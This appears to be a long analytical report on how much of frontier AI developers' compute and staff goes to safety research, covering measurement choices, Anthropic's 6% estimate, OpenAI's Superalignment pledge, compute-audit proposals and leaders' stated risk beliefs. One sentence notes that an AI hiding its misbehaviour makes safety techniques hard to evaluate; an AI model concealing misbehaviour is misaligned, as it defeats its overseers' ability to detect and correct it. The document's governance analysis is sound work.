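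Because the forces that could raise safety's share are uncertain, some people want companies to commit in advance to raising it. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by ptd (2026), proposes giving safety 25% of compute when models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of model capability, and more after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure comes from nuclear plants, where safety often takes 20–30% of capital costs at the low end. The comparison is loose, and ptd calls the proposal obviously not enough, but it would at least stop a company from presenting a growing safety budget as a substitute for a larger share.

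### Which quantity matters for risk

Whether the developer that grew tenfold became safer depends on how safety research reduces risk.

If everyone can use whatever anyone discovers, a reliable way to detect deception in a model would protect the whole field, no matter who found it or what fraction of a budget it took. On this assumption, only the amount of safety work matters, and going from 10 units to 60 is a large improvement. The assumption fits published research best. It doesn't fit a company's testing of its own model well, because a rival can copy the method but must still test its own model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring a minimum share of compute for safety and having companies publish nearly all the code and results from it, which would make the assumption more accurate. Publication is partly meant to guard against cheating, since a company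 has little reason to disguise valuable capability work as safety work if it must then give that work to its competitors.

If safety has to keep pace with capability, the ratio between them matters more. Carlsmith describes this using two levels of AI capability. A developer's safety range is the most powerful AI it can build and use safely. Its capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or used so far, which is different from the frontier of the whole field. Safety research raises the safety range, capability research raises the capability frontier, and the aim is to keep the frontier within the range. A developer also needs to know where both levels are and be able to stop when they get too close.

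Suppose one unit of capability work raises the capability frontier by one point, and one unit of safety work raises the safety range by some larger number of points. The table shows how much safety margin the developer gains or loses in a year for three invented values of that larger number.

| Points of safety range per unit of safety work | 100 units, 10% on safety | 1,000 units, 6% on safety |
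|---|---|---|
| 5 | −40 | −640 |
| 12 | +30 | −220 |
| 20 | +110 | +260 |

Nobody knows which row describes the real world. In the top row, safety research is too unproductive to keep up at either share, so growth makes the company fall behind faster. In the middle row, the small developer gets a little safer each year, while the large one loses 220 points of margin despite doing six times as much safety work. In the bottom row, safety research is so productive that growth helps even with a lower share.

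Carlsmith calls this a toy model, and real research often changes both levels at once. The productivity of safety work could also change. *AI for AI safety*, also by Carlsmith, describes two feedback loops, in which AI systems speed up capability research and safety research respectively. If human researchers still limit the pace of safety work while AI takes over capability work, he expects developers to quickly build systems too capable to control unless they hold back a great deal. A safety share that was enough when people did all the research could then be far too small.

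Gan assumes something close to the ratio view. In his model, how fast safety knowledge accumulates depends on safety's share of compute, regardless of the total. A developer that grew tenfold while keeping that share constant would learn about safety no faster. This is an assumption rather than a finding, and someone who thinks researchers learn more from a hundred experiments than from ten will reject it.

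More spending can't speed up some safety work, such as writing laws and adapting institutions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing companies keep secrets, while a public debate about the rules needs openness. If this kind of work is what reduces risk, the number of years before dangerous AI arrives is the quantity to watch. Carlsmith's toy model allows for this, because a developer that stops can wait for the safety range to rise.

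Growth shortens the time available for safety work even when it funds more of it. In Gan's baseline, capability advances with the square root of the compute devoted to it. Increasing capability work from 90 units to 940 would make capability advance about 3.2 times as fast, so a level that was three years away would arrive in about eleven months. A safety project that needed two years would then finish too late, even with 60 units of safety work, unless some of that work could speed it up.

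Where a company gets the compute for extra safety work also affects how much time it has before new capabilities arrive. Gan again starts with 50% of compute in capability research and 5% in safety, which leaves 45% for customers. Raising safety to 15% by taking compute from customers doesn't change when any new capability arrives. Taking the same 10 points from capability research slows progress by about 11%. Safety's share of research rises from 9% to around a quarter in both cases, so it isn't possible to tell from the share alone whether the company has slowed down.

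In Gan's scenario, if customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received and the developer uses the freed compute for safety early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers it by less than one further percentage point. A drawback of slowing down in the model is that people spend longer living with each generation of imperfect AI. But the result depends on compute being able to produce safety knowledge. When Gan assumes that much safety progress happens without dedicated compute, slowing capability research becomes a better way to improve safety.

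Dean and Larsen put more weight on time. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that recursive self-improvement might cause. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to agree on something more durable.

Leaders who are equally afraid could therefore run their companies very differently. One who thinks the amount spent on safety matters most has a sincere reason to grow and can let safety's share fall. One who thinks the share matters most should protect it as the company grows, and one who thinks time matters most should want the whole field to slow down. Amodei moved toward the last view in September 2026, when he called for pacing.

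### When a careful newcomer joins an industry

A company whose safety share falls as it grows may still raise the industry's share. Suppose, again for illustration, that its rivals together do 900 units of capability work and 30 of safety work, and that the careful developer joins them at its original size, with 90 units of capability work and 10 of safety work.

| Case | Capability work | Safety work | Capability per unit of safety |
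|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals alone | 900 | 30 | 30 |
| Newcomer joins, rivals don't respond | 990 | 40 | 24.75 |
| Rivals respond by raising capability work to 1,110 | 1,200 | 40 | 30 |
| Newcomer takes its 10 units of safety work from rivals | 990 | 30 | 33 |
| Rivals copy the newcomer and do half again as much safety work | 990 | 55 | 18 |
| Newcomer grows to 1,000 units with 6% on safety | 1,840 | 90 | 20.4 |

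The newcomer lowers the ratio from 30 to 24.75. If its arrival leads rivals to raise their capability work above 1,110 units, an increase of about 23%, without adding safety work, the ratio rises above 30 and is worse than before the newcomer joined. If rivals increased their safety work by the same percentage as their capability work, the ratio would stay below 30 however much they grew. Race models differ on whether competitors would speed up.

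Where the newcomer's safety researchers come from matters as much as how rivals respond. If the researchers would otherwise have done the same work at a rival that doesn't replace them, the industry gains 90 units of capability work and no safety work, and the ratio rises to 33. This is a realistic possibility, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, although they may have expected to get more done at their own company.

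The race to the top works in the other direction. If rivals raise their safety work from 30 units to 45, the industry's ratio falls to 18, even though safety is still under 5% of the rivals' research. The extra 15 units are more than the newcomer's entire safety program, so a small company could do more good by influencing its rivals than through its own research.

The last row of the table is the best case for growth. The newcomer's safety share has dropped from 10% to 6%, but it is still nearly twice the rivals' 3.2%, so the newcomer improves the industry's ratio more than it did when it was small. The industry also does three times as much safety work as it did before the newcomer joined. Rivals would have to almost double their capability work to cancel the improvement in the ratio, though a company of 1,000 units gives them much more reason to do so than a company of 100.

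Timelines shorten in all of these cases. If Gan's square-root rule applied to the whole industry's capability work as a single effort, the small newcomer would speed up the field by about 5% and the large one by 43%. The true effect is probably smaller, because companies duplicate much of each other's secret research. The newcomer's safety share matters even to someone who cares only about the ratio, because if it falls below 3.2% as the company grows, the industry does more capability work per unit of safety work than it would have without the newcomer, even if no rival responds.

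## Measuring safety's share

A careful newcomer raises its industry's safety share only while its own share stays above its rivals'. Checking this requires measuring those shares, which means deciding what counts as safety, which resource to count, what to divide by, and what period to cover. Because these choices affect the result, two people working honestly from the same company's records could report different shares, for example 4% and 11%.

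### Anthropic's 6%

The most useful published figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety research took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20. The company released the estimate on September 17, 2026, a few days after Amodei called for a slowdown, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The report also covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents.

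According to IT之家, Anthropic called this estimate conservative because it didn't count work as safety research if the work also improved capability, and because it left out the compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers.

Both omissions lower the figure. By how much depends mostly on how much mixed work the company does, which could be a lot because reinforcement learning serves both purposes. Anthropic's other caution, that safety research needs relatively little compute, would still apply even if the company had classified every chip perfectly.

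News reports disagree about what another figure in the same release, 12%, measures. IT之家 interpreted it as safety's share of AI-driven research, which would mean that safety's share there is twice its overall share. EconoTimes interpreted it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which would make it a measure of automation rather than safety.

If IT之家 is right, safety's share of the rest of Anthropic's research must be below 6%. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If AI-driven research also used 26% of the compute (the two shares needn't match), safety's share of the remaining research would be about 4%. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. This gives some support to the other reading, because a company considering such a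 limit would want to know the current share. But that is only an inference, so it doesn't settle the disagreement. Neither reading makes 12% the company's overall safety share.

### What counts as safety

Anthropic counted mixed work as capability work, as Dean and Larsen do in their pacing proposal. Dean and Larsen's main examples of capability work are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running AI models inside the company to help with any of these. They admit they can't define capability work precisely, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as no company can make its models much more capable using compute labeled as something else.

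That is sensible for a rule about speed but less helpful for measuring safety, because research that isn't capability work isn't necessarily safety work. Westover and Sheffield reject what they call the simplest robust rule, counting everything an AI company does as capability work, partly because companies should be free to use their remaining compute for safety. But their own definition also excludes narrow product development from the capability total. A developer that spent 10% of its research compute on a better shopping assistant and nothing on safety could truthfully report that 10% of its research isn't capability work.

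Westover and Sheffield also think it hardly matters how a definition classifies work that uses little compute. They are right if the goal is to slow AI down, but that work might be the most interesting part to look at when judging a company's commitment to safety.

Work that a company calls safety may serve other purposes. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a dangerous pathogen guards against catastrophe, while filters for swearing or copyrighted song lyrics protect the company's reputation and reduce its legal risk. All three may run on the same chips and belong to the same team, but a measure of work to prevent serious harm should include only the pathogen filter.

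### Which resource to count

Anthropic counts compute, which outsiders can verify fairly easily. Counting people is the older method, and the best-known counts are now history.

In August 2024, Fortune reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that departures had cut the number of people there working on long-term AGI safety from about 30 to about 16. The New York Times put OpenAI's workforce at about 1,700 around the same time, so 16 people were roughly 1% of it. But that total includes salespeople and lawyers. If, for illustration, 500 of the 1,700 were researchers, the share would be about 3%. Kokotajlo's count was also narrow, and including people who tested models before release or worked against misuse would raise the share further.

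In August 2024, Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote that their AGI safety team had grown by 39% the year before and by another 37% so far that year, or about 90% in total. The team's share of the lab rose only if the rest of the lab grew more slowly.

Counts from 2026 that use one definition for all the frontier developers would be far more useful. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues listed the number of researchers among the measures they considered relatively neglected. They suggested that outside groups use public sources to estimate both this number and how companies distribute their compute.

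The proposal from Chan and colleagues mainly concerns research done by AI systems, which is making headcounts less informative. Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, 10 of them on safety, and its AI agents do three days of work for every day a human works. If the agents divide their time as the people do, safety still gets 10% of the labor. If the agents work only on capability, safety gets 2.5%, even though 10% of the researchers still work on safety. Chan and colleagues therefore want each company to track several measures together, including how researchers spend their time, how the company divides its compute, and what share of its research spending goes to capital rather than labor.

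They want companies to measure progress as well as effort. Staff surveys and tests of AI systems could show whether automation is speeding up safety research as much as capability research. They suspect it may not be, because safety is harder to measure. For example, if an AI hides its misbehavior, it can be hard to tell whether a safety technique has worked. If they are right, a developer could hold safety at 10% of its people, chips and money while safety research fell steadily behind capability research.

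One recommendation is that governments set up confidential reporting for AI companies, perhaps with totals for the whole industry. Companies would probably accept this more readily than publishing their own figures. But an industry total would hide the differences between developers, which anyone testing the effect of leaders' beliefs needs to see.

Measuring safety's share by spending counts both staff and compute, but most of a frontier developer's research spending goes to compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Even if the remaining $2.9 billion all went to researchers' pay, compute would still be 59% of research spending. If a developer with these costs gave safety 6% of its research compute and 15% of its research staff, safety would get at most about 10% of its research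 spending.

### What to divide by

Dean and Larsen give two example disclosures. In the first, a developer at full speed puts 64% of all its compute into capability research, 4% into other research and 4% into misuse classifiers. In the second, a paced developer, which has moved compute away from capability research, puts 19% into capability research, 11% into other research, 11% into misuse classifiers and 51% into serving customers. Each developer leaves 7% of its compute idle. The table counts all non-capability research as safety research.

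| What counts as safety | Divided by | Full speed | Paced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | All compute | 4% | 11% |
| Research only | Compute in use | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Research only | Research compute | 5.9% | 37% |
| Research and classifiers | All compute | 8% | 22% |
| Research and classifiers | Research compute plus classifiers | 11% | 54% |

All five figures in a column describe the same developer. The choice of total also affects how much a policy change seems to achieve. Pacing raises safety research from 4 units to 11, less than a threefold increase, but safety's share of research compute rises sixfold because capability research shrinks so much.

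Safety's share at Anthropic falls below 6% when the total includes more than research compute. If safety received 6% of the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025, it received about $250 million, which is 3.6% of the company's spending on all compute and 2.5% of its total expenses. These figures are rough because they apply one week's split to the previous year's budget, and the 2.5% excludes safety researchers' pay.

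The date of the total matters too, as OpenAI's best-known safety promise shows. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. It promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured to date, spread over four years. That amount was fixed when OpenAI was about to get much bigger, so it is easy to overestimate the promise by remembering it as 20% of all OpenAI's compute.

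If OpenAI meant a fifth of the roughly 0.2 gigawatts of compute it had at the end of 2023, that was 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 1.9 gigawatts it had two years later. With half of its compute serving customers, that would be about 4% of its research compute. OpenAI may also have been counting chips it had ordered but not yet received. If the total was 0.5 gigawatts, a fifth of it would be about 5% of all the compute OpenAI had two years later and a little over 10% of its research compute.

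The four-year period was also ambiguous. OpenAI could have meant a fifth of those machines for all four years, or a fifth of their output for one year, spread over four, which would be a quarter as much.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never came close to getting its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Outsiders had to rely on such accounts because they had no published figures for the original stock or the team's use of it. (OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead of August 2026 is a different quantity.)

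### Over what period

A single week can misrepresent safety's usual share of a frontier developer's compute, because a big training run can tie up a large part of its chips for much longer than a week, and safety tests tend to bunch up before a release. If a developer gives safety 10% of its research compute in nine weeks of a quarter, and 2% in the three weeks when it is training a new model, safety's share for the quarter is 8%, but disclosing a single week would show either 10% or 2%. Anthropic may have chosen an ordinary week in July, but one week of data can't show whether it did.

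Measuring safety's share over longer periods also requires care, because these companies grow so fast. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute in the first half of a year and gives safety 10% of them, then uses 300 units in the second half and gives safety 5%. The average of the two percentages is 7.5%. But safety received 25 units out of 400, so its share for the year was 6.25%, and by December it was down to 5%.

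According to IT之家, Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes and hopes to keep publishing such data. It also expects the numbers to change if companies coordinate on pacing. A second figure calculated the same way would be more useful than the first because it would show whether safety's share is rising or falling.

### Auditing compute by purpose

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed verified compute allocation disclosures, in which companies would regularly produce such figures and outsiders would check them.

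A company would first log every job that runs on its chips and how many chip-hours it used. For a research job, the log would also include the person responsible, the code and datasets, and any AI agent that started it. For a job that serves customers, it would include the model, the amount of data processed, whether any of that data later goes into training, and a transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep one. Without the entry about training, a company could improve its models with its customers' conversations and count the compute as customer service. In the full-speed example, 2% of all compute goes to customer jobs whose data is later used for training.

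The company would then convert its chips to a common unit, use both AI and human judgment to sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and estimate how much of its fleet was idle. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, with projects that use more compute having a higher chance of selection. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

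The random sample takes little effort and is a fairly strong check. If capability work made up 10% of the compute a company labeled as something else, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If it made up only 2%, the chance would drop to about 45%, though frequent disclosures would give the auditor many more opportunities to find one. This assumes the auditor can recognize capability work from a description, which won't always be true.

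Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even against such a company. That would easily be accurate enough to tell whether capability research takes 64% of a company's compute or 19%. But if they mean 6% of all compute, the possible error is bigger than the entire safety research program in their full-speed example. Their system would therefore be much better at catching a company that does too much capability research than at measuring how much safety research it does.

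Using compute outside the company and classifying capability work as something else are among the evasions that worry Dean and Larsen most. Neither requires an outright lie. Once a number matters, the people who classify computing jobs have a reason to resolve every doubtful case in the same direction. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their figures where false statements carry a penalty. They would start with the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and move to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible. They expect chief executives and boards would then want to be very sure of the numbers themselves.

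In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that auditors must also verify how much compute a company has, because it could do forbidden work on machines they don't know about. The company would have plenty of other compute to hide those machines among. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Hidden capability research would also make safety's share look larger than it is. If the developer in the full-speed example did another 32 units of capability research on hidden machines, safety's share of its research would be 4% instead of 5.9%.

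Lifland also raises the possibility that a company could have its publicly released models do AI research outside the company, then smuggle the results back in. An auditor who checked only the internal research machines would miss that research.

The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to admit will also monitor its compute figures. If they use Dean and Larsen's categories, or any others that rivals also adopt, outsiders could compare the figures across companies. Otherwise the companies' audited percentages will measure different things.

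### Errors to check for

Four mistakes account for much of the confusion about safety's share:

- Mixing denominators. OpenAI's 20% was a share of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, and Anthropic's 6% was a share of research compute in July 2026. Putting them side by side makes OpenAI's promise look more than three times as generous, when by the end of 2025 a fulfilled promise might have amounted to 4% of research compute.
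- Relabeling. If a company moves a team that makes models more reliable from its product division to its safety division, safety's share rises and nobody does anything different. When a definition changes, ask for the previous year's figure under the new one.
- Counting product moderation. Filters for offensive or copyrighted material grow with the number of customers, so including them can make a company look more worried about catastrophe when it has only become more popular.
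- Taking one week as typical. A single week can fall in the middle of a training run or a burst of testing before a release, and it can't show a trend.

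## Comparing belief, share and scale across developers

Comparing the five frontier developers requires three facts about each: how dangerous its leader thinks AI is, how much of its research goes to safety, and how big it is. Epoch AI has estimated the size of all five. The leaders' beliefs are harder to compare because they have described the danger in different words and at different times. The data on safety's share are by far the weakest, since only Anthropic has a recent figure worth using.

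### What the leaders say about the danger

Two of the five have estimated the chance of catastrophe. Dario Amodei said at an Axios event in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in February 2025 that he saw a 20% chance of annihilation. Amodei's phrase is broader because it also covers outcomes that most people might survive, such as a permanent dictatorship. Musk could therefore think extinction is more likely than Amodei does, even though his number is lower.

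On Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the risk non-zero and probably non-negligible. He refused to give a figure because it would suggest a precision nobody has. At a Federal Reserve conference that month, Sam Altman listed losing control of AI among the outcomes that scare him. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expressed much milder concerns in a July essay on "personal superintelligence". He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly.

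In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but Musk and Zuckerberg didn't. Musk's absence is weak evidence that he was less worried, because two months earlier he had signed a call for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He also founded xAI that year.

Most of these statements are more than a year old, and some of the leaders have probably changed their minds. Amodei became more cautious in September 2026, and 25% may no longer be his figure.

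Leaders also adjust their tone to their audience. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Lawyers want a prospectus to list every risk and bankers want the company to sound normal, so the document is a poor guide to what anyone at Anthropic believes.

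### The five side by side

The compute figures below are Epoch AI's median estimates, in H100-equivalents. A blank cell means there is no sound figure to compare with Anthropic's.

| Developer and leader | Dated statement of risk | Safety share | Compute, end of 2024 | Compute, end of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Amodei | 25% chance of things going very badly (September 2025); more prudence needed (September 2026) | About 6% of research compute, one week in July 2026 | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7× |
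| OpenAI, Altman | Loss of control among the outcomes that scare him; no number (July 2025) | | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind, Hassabis | Non-zero and probably non-negligible; no number (July 2025) | | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8× |
| Meta, Zuckerberg | New safety concerns; no number (July 2025) | | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI, Musk | 20% chance of annihilation (February 2025) | | 203,000 | 635,000 | 3.1× |

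The figure for SpaceXAI is slightly higher than the 615,000 in Epoch AI's chip explorer. The growth rates are rough. If the two estimates for Anthropic were wrong in opposite directions, its compute could have grown from about threefold to twelvefold.

All the compute figures include chips that serve customers as well as chips used for research. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and Google DeepMind had on the order of a million, so either could have had the most. Anthropic was probably still third, since its total was 1.19 million and part of that served customers.

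### Reading the table for each answer

If belief predicts safety's share, Anthropic and SpaceXAI should have higher shares than Meta. The table isn't enough to test this because it gives a share for only one of the five companies. That share, Anthropic's 6%, could be the highest of the five or the lowest.

The idea that belief predicts scale fits poorly when the five developers are compared on size alone. The two leaders who gave numbers run the third-largest and the smallest. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match perfectly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. In a ranking of leaders by stated fear, Amodei and Musk belong in the top two places, Altman and Hassabis in the next two, and Zuckerberg plainly last. The order within each pair is unclear, and the four possible rankings give correlations with compute of −0.1 to −0.4.

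Growth fits a little better, because Anthropic grew fastest in 2025, but SpaceXAI grew slowest and the correlation is between −0.3 and 0.3. The fit would look quite good without Musk, but dropping a case after seeing the results isn't a fair test. The starting date also matters a lot for SpaceXAI. The company didn't exist before 2023 and had about 200,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2024, so it grew very fast before 2025.

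Musk has since rented part of that capacity to a competitor. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic use all of its Colossus 1 data center, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. A leader who thought safety depended on outgrowing his rivals probably wouldn't do that unless he trusted this rival or needed the rent to buy more chips. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027, so Musk quite possibly needed the rent.

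Anthropic has probably closed some of the gap with OpenAI since these estimates were made. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that OpenAI's compute spending was growing only threefold a year. If Anthropic overtook both OpenAI and Google DeepMind while the others stayed in order, the correlation between fear and size would rise to about 0.4 at most. Random rankings of five companies produce a correlation at least that high about a quarter of the time.

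Testing whether belief predicts both share and scale also requires the missing safety figures, and this answer has the same poor fit on scale. The compute columns are most consistent with belief predicting neither, but they are weak evidence because a real but moderate effect could easily be hidden among five companies with such different histories.

### Meta and scale without much fear

Meta is the best evidence that a developer can become very large without a leader who is strongly worried about catastrophe. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Meta owned roughly 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. Meta Superintelligence Labs probably had about half of it. Much of the rest ran the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, and advertising brings in more than $200 billion a year.

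Meta turned sharply toward frontier AI in 2025. It spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Zuckerberg promised the new division industry-leading levels of compute and offered top researchers enormous pay packages. Meta had money and was behind, which is enough to explain these moves. Google had a similar motive, since its leaders had seen ChatGPT as an existential threat to its search business in 2023.

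Meta signed another cloud contract with CoreWeave in April 2026, and in May Epoch AI described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. By June, Meta was planning to charge businesses for an AI agent that works through WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram.

So a company can scale without strongly believing in catastrophic risk, at least if it already has a very profitable business. Belief may still have mattered for Anthropic, which had no advertising business in 2021 and had to persuade people to join and fund it. We also can't tell from Meta's case what Zuckerberg would have done if he had been more frightened. He might have started earlier or kept to advertising.

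### Safe Superintelligence and fear without products

Ilya Sutskever, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then, to protect the research from commercial pressure.

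SSI stayed small compared with frontier developers. The Wall Street Journal put its staff at about 20 in March 2025. SSI still had no product in November 2025, when Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had raised $3 billion. If it spent a third of that in one year renting chips at $2 an hour each, it would have about 57,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a twentieth of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

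Sutskever argued that this comparison is misleading because larger companies use so much of their compute to serve customers. He has a point, but those 57,000 H100-equivalents would still be about 6% of the compute OpenAI had for research alone.

For its first year and a half, SSI combined strong belief with a small scale and no products. It's a weaker counterexample than it looks, because Sutskever also thought that the field had reached the limits of simply adding compute and needed new ideas. A leader with the same fears and more faith in compute might have tried to build something much bigger. Sutskever told Patel that the plan could change if superintelligence took a long time, or if the world would benefit from seeing powerful AI in use. A product launch would end the contrast with Anthropic.

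SSI's safety share is also hard to estimate. Its founders said they would work on safety and capabilities together, advancing capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Nearly all of that work counts as safety under a loose definition, but hardly any of it might count under the strict rule Anthropic used for its 6%, which classifies mixed research as capabilities.

Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025. Sutskever refused, but Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left for Meta. This suggests that a small company can avoid having customers more easily than it can stop rich competitors from hiring its leaders.

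### Anthropic from 2021 to its share listing

Anthropic is the clearest case, because its leaders' fears are well documented and it has grown enormously. It began in 2021 with seven founders and had a safety team before it had a product. Nolan reports that most of its early staff came from the AI safety community.

Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its revenue grew faster, from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to documents shown to investors and reported by Fortune (2026). The table adds compute spending from Epoch AI and the filing, and third-quarter revenue from Mowshowitz.

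| Period | Staff | Revenue | Compute spending | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Seven founders | | | A safety team, no product |
| 2023 | | | $433 million | |
| 2024 | About 940 at year end | | $2.5 billion | |
| 2025 | | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | |
| First half of 2026 | | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About 5,300 at quarter end | $16.8 billion | Nearly $10 billion | About 6% of research compute, one week in July |

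Research and development cost $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a chart that R&D World published alongside *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026). That is about as much as Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent in total in 2025. The research figure probably includes a lot of pay in shares, which became more expensive as the company's value rose, so research itself may have grown less than spending did.

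The amount of safety work has almost certainly gone up. Anthropic spent just under $19 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026. If 60% of that went to research, as in 2025, and safety got 6% of the research compute throughout, safety used about $680 million. Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2023 was $433 million, so safety must have received less that year. It also received less in 2024, unless it took nearly half of that year's research compute.

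It is much less clear whether safety's share fell, because there is no earlier figure to compare with the one for July 2026. There is some reason to suspect it did. Anthropic's annual rate of spending on compute grew elevenfold, from about $3.6 billion at the end of 2024 to close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its staff grew only 5.6-fold. If safety researchers stayed the same fraction of the staff, and each kept using the same dollar amount of compute, safety compute would have grown 5.6-fold and its share of all compute would have halved. If research also kept the same share of total compute, the figure that was 6% in July 2026 would have been about 12% at the end of 2024.

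That illustration could easily be wrong. Safety researchers now study larger models and run their own AI agents, so each probably uses far more compute than in 2024. Also, many of the new employees sell or support products, and safety's share of the research staff could have risen or fallen.

Other evidence of a decline concerns culture. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers Adler knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Someone could hold that view even if safety's share of effort had doubled, because it is about how dangerous Anthropic is.

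Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and closed its first day valued at about $1.76 trillion, though the price later fell a good deal. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that, as a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty legally allows directors to spend more on safety than shareholders would like, but it doesn't set a minimum.

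Anthropic's safety effort grew enormously, and its total scale grew even more. Safety's share of its effort may have fallen, but this is still only a suspicion.

### Money, customers and rivals

Customer demand for Claude can explain Anthropic's growth without any role for fear, because serving customers takes chips. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. OpenAI's tripled over the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in almost twice what it spent on compute. An ordinary software company with the same sales would presumably have bought a similar number of chips.

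Investors have been willing to fund more scaling. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) used Anthropic's buildout to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Investors can want a stake in a company growing this fast without sharing Amodei's fears.

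Anthropic has enough cash to triple its safety compute without running out of money. Its roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy compute limit how freely it can spend that cash, but a shortage of chips, researchers or good projects still explains the 6% safety share better than a shortage of money does.

Rivalry could explain the growth as well. Mowshowitz reads the filing as Anthropic telling investors that its business will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. A leader who did not fear AI could make the same argument.

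Amodei has given a reason that does depend on fear. In October 2026 he answered Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed Anthropic's $500 billion in compute deals among the signs that Anthropic was behaving like any other company. Amodei said the company's strategy, the race to the top, was "hugely more effective" from the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the full reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and, in his summary, Amodei regards the compute deals themselves as ordinary business. If they are, fear of catastrophe isn't needed to explain them.

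The two explanations predict different behavior if growth becomes unprofitable. A purely commercial company would then stop buying chips, while one that believed its presence at the frontier made the world safer would try to keep going. Anthropic's 2026 accounts don't show that it has had to make that choice.

### How little five companies can show

Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways. If belief and scale were unrelated, their rankings would match perfectly in 1 of 120 cases, or 0.8% of the time. Four other orderings differ from a perfect match only by a swap of two neighbors, so a match at least that close would happen by chance in 5 of 120 cases, or about 4% of the time.

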